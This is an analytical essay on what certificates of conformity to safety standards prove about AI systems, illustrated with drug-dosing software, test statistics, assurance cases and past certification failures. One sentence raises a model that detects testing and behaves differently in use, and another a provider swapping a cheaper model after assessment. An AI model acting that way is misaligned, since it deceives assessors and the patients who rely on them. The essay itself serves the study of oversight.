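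Since November 2018, Ohio has given companies that suffer a data breach a defence against certain private lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's framework for cybersecurity or the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. This goes further than the Texas and Colorado defences because it can defeat a claim by the people whose data a company lost. But it covers only claims that poor security caused the breach, so a company with excellent security could still be liable for what its hiring system does with the data.

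## The argument from conformity to safety, premise by premise

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying the drug-dosing software from earlier, and the maker shows it a certificate of conformity to an AI standard. A manager concludes that the software is safe. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. A drug-dosing system that meets the standard's requirements is acceptably safe.
2. The assessor correctly found that this system meets them.
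3. The hospital will use the system that the assessor examined, in the conditions that the assessment covered.

If all three premises are true, the software is acceptably safe at this hospital. If any of them is false, the software may still be safe, but the certificate doesn't show that it is.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't support the argument in this form, because the standard's requirements apply to the maker's organisation. The argument is stronger with a standard that sets requirements for the software itself.

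### Whether the requirements make a system safe

The best reason to trust a standard is that its committee has learned from past failures. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, was published in 2011 as the third revision of a 1982 standard. Many of its requirements have an obvious purpose. For instance, developers must record which version of the software they tested, because otherwise the results might apply to a different version from the one that flies. Aviation software also has an excellent safety record.

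Even so, nobody has shown that the standard deserves the credit. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway report that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. They point out that careful developers could explain the good record, and several participants at a workshop they organised in 2014 thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard. Standards are also hard to compare by counting serious accidents, because such accidents are so rare. Graydon and Holloway call reliance on an untested standard an experiment, since developers build the software first and only later find out whether it was safe. The experiment is unplanned because nobody collects the data that would make it informative.

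Software can also be correct without being safe. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs an argument that DO-178C relies on but never states, which is that software is acceptably safe because it does what its requirements specify. This works in aviation because a separate safety process is supposed to put everything that safety demands into the requirements. The same process sets how strict the checks must be, from level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic down to level E.

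Without that process, the argument fails. The dosing software could meet every requirement in its specification and still poison patients with weak kidneys if nobody wrote a requirement about kidney function. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would be a poor choice in fields where software developers write their own requirements. Many AI providers write their own. EN 18286 requires them to derive system requirements from the law, but it leaves the details of risk management to a standard that is still a draft.

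The reasons behind a standard's requirements can be hard to find. According to Holloway and Graydon, the DO-178C committee broadly agreed that it needed nearly all of its objectives but agreed much less about why. This becomes a problem when technology changes. At its strictest level, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. A neural network computes its output mostly by multiplying and adding numbers, so its code contains few such decisions. A handful of tests could satisfy the requirement and leave almost all of the network's behaviour unexamined. A committee would have to know which dangers the original requirement was meant to catch before it could write an equivalent for neural networks.

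AI standards can't draw on a record like aviation's. TR 24028 said in 2020 that measurements of quality were yet to be established, and committees have since written requirements for kinds of systems that have been in wide use for only a few years. Lessons from older software may not apply to AI. For example, Graydon and Holloway write that a rule against most backward jumps may have prevented errors in assembly language but makes no sense in most modern programming languages.

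Defenders of AI standards can reasonably reply that the alternative is worse. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle until somebody breaks it into tasks that others can check. They suggest that, where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard should require a staged release, in which the provider starts with a few users and watches for early signs of harm. The hospital could begin with one ward and have a pharmacist check every dose. This approach is sensible because the committee doesn't need to know in advance what is safe.

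A standard can also help indirectly. Graydon and Holloway suggest that it might teach developers good practice, keep incompetent companies out of the market, or give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design.

These replies support the claim that a standard makes systems *safer*, but the hospital needs to know that the software is safe *enough*. Even if following a standard cuts dangerous doses from 1 in 1,000 prescriptions to 1 in 2,000, the software may still be far too dangerous to use. A maker that stops at the standard may also miss improvements. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that reliability can be measured for some software but not all, so standards are unlikely to require measuring it. A maker that could have measured its software's failure rate, but only did what the standard required, might never find out that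 it could have reduced the risk further.

### Whether the assessor was right

An assessor's finding deserves some trust. Accredited certifiers have to show that they are competent and impartial. They work from written evidence, return for further audits, and have a reputation to lose.

The main worry is that the maker usually chooses and pays the certifier, so a certifier that refuses many certificates may lose clients to a more lenient one. Customers can't easily punish the lenient certifier, because its certificates look much like other certifiers'. Graydon and Holloway mention anecdotes about lenient assessors of safety-critical software. These are weak evidence, but researchers have also run trials of auditors' incentives in other industries.

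A certifier's reputation protects customers only if somebody eventually finds out about its bad audits. If a certified crane collapses, investigators will want to know who inspected it. But if certified software gives a frail patient slightly too much of a drug, doctors may blame the illness, which would leave the certifier's reputation intact.

Honest assessors can also reach different results from the same evidence. DO-178C doesn't give the reasons for its objectives, and Holloway and Graydon think this may help explain why companies find some assessors more demanding than others. An assessor who doesn't know what a requirement is for has to guess how much evidence is enough.

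### What a run of successful tests supports

An assessor who tests the software doesn't have to rely on the maker's documents, but it takes a lot of tests to support a strong claim. Suppose the software has the same chance *p* of giving a dangerous dose on every prescription, and that the tests are independent. The probability that *n* tests reveal no dangerous dose is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below *p* with 95% confidence, the assessor needs enough tests to make this probability 5% or less:

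(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small *p* gives *n* ≥ 3/*p*, approximately

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives tables based on the same rule.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
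| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

A run of 3,000 successful tests supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a hospital that writes 1,000 prescriptions a day, that could still mean nearly one dangerous dose every day. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

The 95% means that software with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would get through 3,000 tests without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that software that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how good such software usually is.

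A computer could probably run 3 million test prescriptions quickly, but somebody has to know the right dose for each one. If a pharmacist takes a minute per prescription, checking them all takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The pharmacist also has to catch every dangerous dose. If half are missed, 3,000 apparently successful tests support a failure rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.

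Ladkin and Littlewood add a condition that assessors often can't meet. The distribution of inputs in use must be "identical" to the distribution in the tests, not merely similar. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In this mode, the software routinely fails at its normal job. The supplier's records of past use probably won't include the mode, because nobody thinks of it as normal use. If a new customer's data occasionally contains that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input matches the records.

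In another of their examples, a developer assured the assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A million tests in a laboratory with good GPS reception would not have revealed this dependence.

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in use, so even a very long run of successful tests could be unrepresentative.

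This kind of testing can't feasibly show that a system meets the strictest safety targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight control system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. Fixing faults along the way doesn't help enough. In one experiment the paper discusses, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

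Testing is still useful. Many AI systems don't need a failure rate of one in a billion, and a few thousand tests can rule out a system that is plainly bad. Testers can also choose cases likely to cause failures, such as patients with weak kidneys or rare combinations of drugs, which often finds faults much faster than random sampling. However, the formula then no longer applies, because these patients aren't a random sample of those the hospital will treat.

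### Whether the system in use is the one assessed

With ordinary software, this premise can be very strong. Every copy is the same, and code doesn't wear out. The hospital can compare a digital fingerprint of its copy with one that the assessor recorded. The EU AI Act also requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose.

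AI systems often change much more than ordinary software. Andrea Ferrario shows this in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* with the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease outbreak brings in many older patients, unlike those in the data the developers used. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to different age groups, and adds a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is still the same system. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment, partly because the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families.

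In this example the premise fails even though nobody has changed the software, because the outbreak brought a different mix of patients from the one the assessor tested the software on.

Ferrario proposes a test for whether a system remains the same over time. The system must keep its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the commitments that define good performance) and its level of trustworthiness. The level combines measures such as accuracy and safety into one score with a few broad steps, so small fluctuations don't count as a change. The emergency system probably fails this test, because the fairness constraints and the new explanations change its profile. It could pass only if the provider had documented plans for these changes in advance and the system had kept its level of trustworthiness.

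The test would make arguments about updates easier to settle, since both sides would have to point to written commitments. Its weak point is the combined score. If better accuracy offsets worse safety, the score can stay on the same step while the system becomes more dangerous. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify how they weight each measure. That would help, but a hospital would still do better to track dangerous errors separately.

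The Act's exemption for planned changes is also difficult to apply to AI. A provider can describe in advance how it will retrain a model, and an assessor can approve the procedure, but nobody can test the retrained model until it exists. The exemption also gives providers a reason to list as many future changes as they can. Ferrario considers it untenable to expect a provider to anticipate and assess every permissible change, especially with generative AI, whose purpose is often vague. People use ChatGPT to answer questions, automate work and cheer themselves up, so it's hard to say which conditions of use an assessment should cover.

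Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often on users' feedback) causes the same problem more gradually. If the maker of the dosing software fine-tunes it every week, last month's tests were on a different model. Repeating the 3,000 tests after each update would take 156,000 test prescriptions a year, or 2,600 hours of a pharmacist's time at a minute each. Even then, the tests would support only the 1 in 1,000 claim. Bisconti and Galisai accept that repeated full evaluations can be too expensive, so they would formally reassess the system only when a change affects its purpose, risks or performance, and rely on monitoring and periodic tests in between. This compromise is reasonable, but it depends on somebody noticing when a small update has affected the risks.

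The people around a system can also change. Bisconti and Galisai describe AI that predicts equipment failures, where the real risk depends on how operators respond to its warnings and how false alarms affect their trust. Likewise, the dosing software might be safe in a hospital where pharmacists question odd doses but dangerous in one where they approve every dose.

Ferrario's emergency system is in use at 12 healthcare institutions. If each modifies its copy, evidence from one may not apply to the others. The Act has no explicit test for when two stand-alone systems count as the same. This matters most when one of them goes wrong, because an authority that acts against a dangerous system under Article 82 also needs to know which other systems share the fault.

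### How much a pass should count

All three premises are open to doubt, so a certificate can't prove that a system is safe. It can still be good evidence of safety, depending on how much more often safe systems are certified than unsafe ones.

Take some purely illustrative figures. Suppose that 80% of drug-dosing systems are safe and that 95% of the safe ones pass the assessment. Out of 1,000 systems, 800 are safe, and 760 of those pass. The result then depends on how many of the 200 unsafe systems also pass:

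| Share of unsafe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Probability that a system that passed is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 760 / 780, or about 97% |
| 60% | 120 | 760 / 880, or about 86% |
| 95% | 190 | 760 / 950, or 80% |

If 95% of unsafe systems pass, the certificate adds nothing to what the hospital already knew, which is that 80% of systems were safe. If 60% pass, the certificate helps a little, but it makes a large difference only when the assessment is strict.

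A weakness in any of the premises can raise the share of unsafe systems that pass. Poorly chosen requirements and lenient assessors let them through. An update can also make a safe system unsafe while it still has its certificate.

The same certificate leaves much more doubt about an unfamiliar technology than about a familiar one, because the probability of safety after a pass also depends on the probability before it. For a new kind of system, the hospital might have reason to think that only half are safe. If 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones pass, a pass raises the probability of safety from 50% to about 61%.

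In this example the hospital would learn more from a failure than from a pass. If 60% of unsafe systems pass, 40 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones fail, so a failing system has a one in three chance of being safe. But companies announce their certificates and have little reason to announce a failed assessment.

To replace these invented figures with real ones, researchers would need to know, without relying on the certificate, which systems are unsafe. They could submit systems with planted faults to several certifiers and count how many pass. The results would depend on which faults the researchers chose, but they would be much more useful to the hospital than knowing how many companies hold a certificate.

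A certification scheme could also make systems safer without giving buyers much information. If makers fix dangerous faults because they expect an audit, the share of safe systems might rise from 80% to 90%. Patients would benefit even if almost every system passed.

### Assurance cases

The main alternative to relying on general requirements is an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptable for a particular use. If the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. For the dosing software, a very small one might look like this:

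- **Conclusion:** the software is acceptably safe for adult patients at this hospital, where at most 1 in 100,000 prescriptions may lead to a dangerous dose.
- **Evidence about the software:** it made no dangerous error on 30,000 prescriptions drawn at random from the hospital's records.
- **Evidence about the staff:** in a trial, pharmacists caught 90% of the dangerous doses that testers had planted.
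- **Argument:** the software makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 prescriptions, and pharmacists catch nine errors in ten, so fewer than 1 in 100,000 reach a patient.
- **Assumption:** future patients will resemble those in the records.

A critic can now challenge specific claims, using details that a certificate doesn't provide. The pharmacists may have been more alert during the trial than they are on a night shift, or the software's real mistakes may look more plausible than the planted ones. The pharmacists' 90% is also only an estimate from a trial.

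An assurance case replaces the general premise about "a system of this kind" with reasons specific to the system being assessed. This is its main advantage for AI, where there is little history to support a general premise. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes a "large inductive gap" between assurance about how software is made and the integrity of the software itself, and proposes narrowing it with an explicit argument about the product. Holloway and Graydon similarly found that they could judge the general shape of DO-178C's argument but needed details of an actual project to judge its strength. They see wisdom in the US aviation regulator's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

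The argument still depends on the other two premises. A reviewer can accept a bad case, and the case goes out of date when the system changes. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to update the case whenever they retrain a model, change the data supply or use the system in new conditions.

A standard can itself require an assurance case. UL 4600, for example, requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) also lists ISO 26262, on car electronics, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, among the standards that promote assurance cases. Conformity to such a standard is only as convincing as the case the assessor accepted, so a buyer should ask to read it. Bisconti and Galisai would like AI standards to include a template and a shared vocabulary for these arguments, so that assessors can follow and challenge them.

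### The dispute over safety cases

Safety engineers disagree about whether it is better to require companies to follow detailed rules or to have them argue that their own designs are safe. Much of the debate goes back to Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea where explosions and fire killed 167 people in 1988. According to *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021), the official inquiry concluded that complying with detailed prescriptive regulations was not enough to ensure safety. For example, the regulations required water spray to cover the whole production deck, but it was physically possible to pump only so much water. Britain then required offshore operators to write safety cases.

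The best-known critic of safety cases is the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who examined their use in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She summarised her objections in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers. Her first objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is and overlook the rest, and that reviewers share this confirmation bias. She thinks prescriptive rules based on historical precedent work better. She also objects that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge a different argument for every system.

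She has a strong example in the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. The military had outsourced the aircraft's safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the accident, described it as a large amount of paper that called the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". The safety case missed obvious risks, and he blamed a wider culture of "paper safety". The review recommended the name "risk case" instead, which doesn't presuppose that the system is safe.

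Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime and so has a stake in its reputation, defends safety cases in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Leveson had written that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the North Sea data don't support her claim. He agrees with her that there are few rigorous studies, and admits it's hard to separate the effect of safety cases from other factors. The study he cites in their favour, a review of perceived benefits, found good support for the view that they improve the identification and control of hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before.

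Wilkinson thinks the remedy for confirmation bias is a capable regulator who challenges the case. Leveson (2014) argues that a required process avoids the problem, because a company that has to follow set steps can't choose which evidence to show. This argument is good for rules that leave little to judgement, such as the dimensions of an electrical socket, but much weaker for current AI standards. A provider following the draft of EN 18286 chooses its own numerical limits, so confirmation bias can lead it to favour limits its system will meet.

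Leveson's preferred alternative also needs historical precedent, which AI mostly lacks. Leveson had used American nuclear submarines as a comparison, but Wilkinson argues that detailed rules are possible for them because one organisation runs a small number of similar designs, whereas offshore platforms differ greatly and belong to many companies. AI systems seem closer to the platforms, since a rule that makes sense for dosing software may be useless for a chatbot.

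Her objection about expertise is harder to answer. In *Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) argues that regulators should *require* safety cases partly because developers know more about their products than regulators do, and a safety case makes developers explain themselves. But a regulator who knows much less than the developer may not notice when the explanation is wrong. With AI, the developers themselves often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

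Defenders of safety cases have accepted much of the criticism. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, agrees that current practice suffers from confirmation bias, from writing arguments after the design is finished, and from treating the case as paperwork. He proposes a process that looks for ways the system may be unsafe. Under this process, the team behind the dosing software would begin by trying to show that it can poison someone, and would use the case to record what they found and fixed.

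Existing methods for putting a number on the strength of a finished case aren't reliable. Rushby (2017) reports that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases. They varied the examples that each method's inventors had used and found that every method could give implausible results. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a case as a collection of evidence and ignoring the logic that connects it.

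Regulators can require both compliance with standards and an argument that the system is safe. British nuclear operators, for example, must produce safety cases and also comply with appropriate standards for software that a safety system depends on, according to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*. This combination seems the most promising for AI too. The standard would require the provider of the dosing software to keep records and test for known hazards, and the safety case would have to explain why that is enough for this hospital's patients.

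The combination still needs reviewers who can recognise a bad argument. One proposal at the 2014 workshop was to investigate whether safety assessors have the skills and education to do this. Researchers could give assessors safety cases with planted flaws, such as a trial that left out patients with weak kidneys, and count how many the assessors accept.

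## Evidence from fields with longer experience of certification

Employers, manufacturers and regulators relied on certificates long before AI companies did, and in some fields researchers can compare certification with records of injuries, pollution or deaths. Certified workplaces are often safer, but this is partly because safer employers choose to get certified.

### Safety management and workplace injuries

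OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001 of the standards with a long record. It required employers to have certain processes but set no maximum number of injuries. ISO 45001 has since replaced it.

Careful employers may have fewer injuries and also be more willing to pay for an audit, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified employers would be misleading. To try to separate the effect of certification from that of being careful, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data on individual American workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according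 to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*.

Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. To see what the 20% means, suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 5.0 to 3.6 in certified factories and from 5.0 to 4.5 in matched factories without certification. The certified factories would presumably have fallen to about 4.5 anyway, so the effect of certification is the further drop from 4.5 to 3.6, which is 20%. The study also found that workplaces that sought certification had fewer injuries than comparable ones to begin with.

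The main weakness is that researchers can match workplaces only on things they have data about. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year, and researchers would then attribute the effect of replacing the machines to the certificate. A matched comparison therefore can't "conclusively prove" the benefit of certification, although BSI, which sells this kind of certification, describes the research as able to do so.

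A larger study in Denmark found no such effect. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't. The adopters' rate of severe accidents was 14% lower two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it, so the gap barely changed. Without the earlier figure, the whole 15% would have looked like an effect of certification.

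The Danish result may also have arisen because employers made their improvements while preparing for the audit. The wish for a certificate would then have reduced accidents, but earlier than the study could detect. Two years is a long time to prepare, though, and Dyreborg and colleagues can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that safer employers chose to certify.

The distinction matters less to a customer than to a government. If safer companies are more likely to hold a certificate, a customer can use it to choose a safe supplier even if certification does not make companies safer. But if a government requires every company to get certified, the certificate no longer helps customers tell safe companies from careless ones, because both will have it. The requirement is then worthwhile only if certification makes companies behave more safely.

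Canada's Certificate of Recognition programmes offer more evidence of an effect. Employers in these programmes volunteer for an audit of their safety management, typically in return for lower insurance premiums and sometimes an advantage in bidding for contracts. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones from 2009 to 2020. Injuries that kept people off work fell 28% more at the certified firms (95% confidence interval 16% to 37%). Injuries that didn't keep anyone off work fell no more at the certified firms than at the uncertified ones.

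This pattern may have arisen because certified firms got better at preventing serious injuries in particular, or because they got better at finding light duties for injured workers, who then didn't count as off work. Light duties probably don't fully explain it, because the rate of high-impact injuries also fell 20% more at certified firms. The benefit was confined to construction and larger firms, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that unmeasured selection may explain some of it.

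Earlier research led by McLeod in British Columbia and Alberta found a smaller effect. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019), injuries that kept people off work fell 12 to 14% more at certified firms. Among British Columbia construction firms with detailed audit scores, those that scored 96 to 100% had fewer injuries than those that only just reached the pass mark of 80%. Six of the audit's 14 elements, most notably incident investigation and hazard control, accounted for most of the difference. A customer would therefore learn more from the score than from the certificate, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't include a score.

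Results elsewhere are weaker. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues (2019) studied 5,147 Spanish firms and found that certification to OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard, was only loosely related to accident rates. Firms with worse safety records seemed more likely to certify, perhaps because they had more reason to want a certificate. Researchers therefore can't assume that selection always biases results in favour of certified firms.

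Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, matched 652 pairs of Korean manufacturing workplaces. The certified ones reported more commitment from managers and more participation by workers, but did not differ significantly in injuries or deaths. Joo and Baek suggest that companies often use the certificate as a symbol. Their data can't establish this, because they come from a single survey and serious accidents are rare. The certified workplaces averaged 27% fewer injuries (0.238 against 0.326), so certification may have a real benefit that the study was too small to detect.

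In a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* identified a small group of certified workplaces that did a lot of safety paperwork but little prevention. Most certified workplaces reported better safety management than uncertified ones, so this group seems to be the exception.

### Quality management and compulsory certification

ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, is a closer model for EN 18286. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. Injury rates at adopters fell slightly, but total injury costs didn't.

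Ambitious companies may be more likely both to grow and to adopt ISO 9001, so selection is a problem here too. But even if the standard caused all the growth, it would have done much more for the companies' business than for their workers' safety. This fits the standard's purpose, which is to give customers what they ordered. EN 18286 is at least aimed at meeting legal requirements that include safety.

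Compulsory certification avoids part of the selection problem, because careless companies can't opt out. In 2005, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made outside certification mandatory for its members. A comparison of members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, covering 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. Companies could still choose whether to belong to Responsible Care, and chemical accidents are rare enough that a modest benefit could be missed.

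### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the assessor comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure each plant's pollution in three seasons a year and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

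Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
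- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end the engineers also took readings at a sample of them. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
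|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess share of readings within the limits in auditors' reports, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Some auditors had probably never taken the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000.

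Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives rather than a few dishonest firms. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the pollution limits barely rose, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants that far exceeded them.

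Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the trial. More honest audits might achieve much less where nobody acts on the results.

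A second team can measure the same chimney a few days later and get a comparable number. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is harder to check this way because it depends more on the auditor's judgement. The Gujarat system would suit tests of AI systems better than it would suit these audits. For hiring systems, for example, a second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of the tests, and the first laboratory's pay could depend on how closely the results agreed.

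### The PIP breast implants

Women in dozens of countries received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. A later review for the English health service found that PIP implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but it found no evidence of a long-term health risk.

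EU law required PIP to have its quality system approved by a notified body, a certifier that a national authority designates to assess products. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which also approved the implants' design file in 2004. Between November 1998 and March 2010, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

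The requirement was sound, since the approved design specified a suitable gel. But the factory didn't follow that design, and the assessment failed to detect this. An inspector could easily have found the problem by comparing PIP's purchases of medical-grade gel with the number of implants it sold, which would have shown that PIP hadn't bought nearly enough gel.

TÜV Rheinland has argued that it was also a victim of the fraud, and that the law didn't require it to search for fraud. The EU Court of Justice largely agreed with the second argument in *Schmitt* (2017), a case brought by a German patient. It ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021, a French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

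The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. An assessor of AI could similarly test the version that customers are using, without telling the provider when. Otherwise a provider could submit one model for assessment and sell access to a cheaper one under the same name, and most customers would have no way to tell.

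### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread mainly through new cladding panels, which had a 3 mm core of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reports that certificates of conformity had become "a powerful marketing tool" for building products by the time the tower was refurbished.

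Arconic, the manufacturer, sold the panels in Britain as Reynobond 55 PE, with a certificate from a construction certifier, the British Board of Agrément (BBA). Builders could rivet the panels on flat or have them folded into trays, called cassettes, that hang on hidden rails. A French laboratory had tested both forms for Arconic in December 2004, and the cassettes burned much more dangerously. Arconic didn't give the BBA that result, and the BBA issued its certificate in January 2008. In April 2014 Arconic sent a copy to the cladding contractor to support the use of the panels on Grenfell Tower, where the builders installed cassettes.

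Arconic also tried to rely on a 1997 test of a panel with a different core and coating, although the laboratory had stated in its report that the results applied only to the specimens tested. In July 2006 Arconic's British sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues about this and admitted in an email that the company had been giving customers certificates that didn't apply to the products they were buying, to see if that would keep them happy.

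The insulation behind the panels had a similar history. Its maker, Celotex, passed a large-scale fire test in 2014 with a test wall that contained fire-resistant boards, and left the boards out of its description of the test. The wall also had different cladding from Grenfell Tower's. The result of a large-scale test applies only to the combination of materials tested, so even a pass without the boards would not have shown that the insulation was safe behind polyethylene panels.

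The most obvious failure was therefore that what the laboratories tested didn't match what the builders used, but the assessment failed too. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry blamed the manufacturers for dishonesty and also criticised the BBA, which depended on fees from the manufacturers it certified and didn't check their claims rigorously enough. The national accreditation body, which was supposed to supervise the BBA, didn't correct this. Checking a certifier's accreditation is sensible, but it wouldn't have protected anyone here.

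The government's guidance was also partly at fault. The law itself was reasonable. It required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the inquiry found that Grenfell Tower's walls didn't. But the guidance treated a Class 0 rating, which came from small-scale tests of a product's surface, as good enough for the outside of tall buildings. A large-scale test for the government in 2001 had shown that panels with a polyethylene core could burn violently despite such a rating. The government didn't publish the result or tighten the guidance.

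The inquiry recommended that a public regulator take over the certification of construction products and that each certificate include all the test results supporting it. If the architects had been given the 2004 results, they could have seen that cassettes and riveted panels behaved very differently. Buyers of AI systems would benefit from the same rule, especially if it covered the tests a system failed.

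### Boiler codes

Steam boilers are the classic example of successful certification. In the early 1900s, several hundred boilers exploded in the United States each year, killing a few hundred people. In the ten years to 2001, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 127 deaths from accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels, or about 13 a year, even though the economy was much larger.

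An 1838 federal law required inspections of steamboat boilers but gave the inspectors no criteria for judging them, and boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law that required pressure tests, limited working pressure and created a federal inspection service. Factories on land had no such law. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company offered their owners insurance together with regular inspections. Hartford had to pay when a boiler it insured blew up, so a lenient inspection could cost it far more than losing a customer.

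In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The boiler had cracked along a seam where two plates overlapped, and the overlap hid the crack from inspectors. Massachusetts responded with detailed rules for boilers in 1907, and other states began to write their own, which often conflicted. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first edition of a common code in 1915. It restricted the use of overlapping seams, so boilermakers who followed it could no longer build large high-pressure boilers with the kind of seam that had failed in Brockton.

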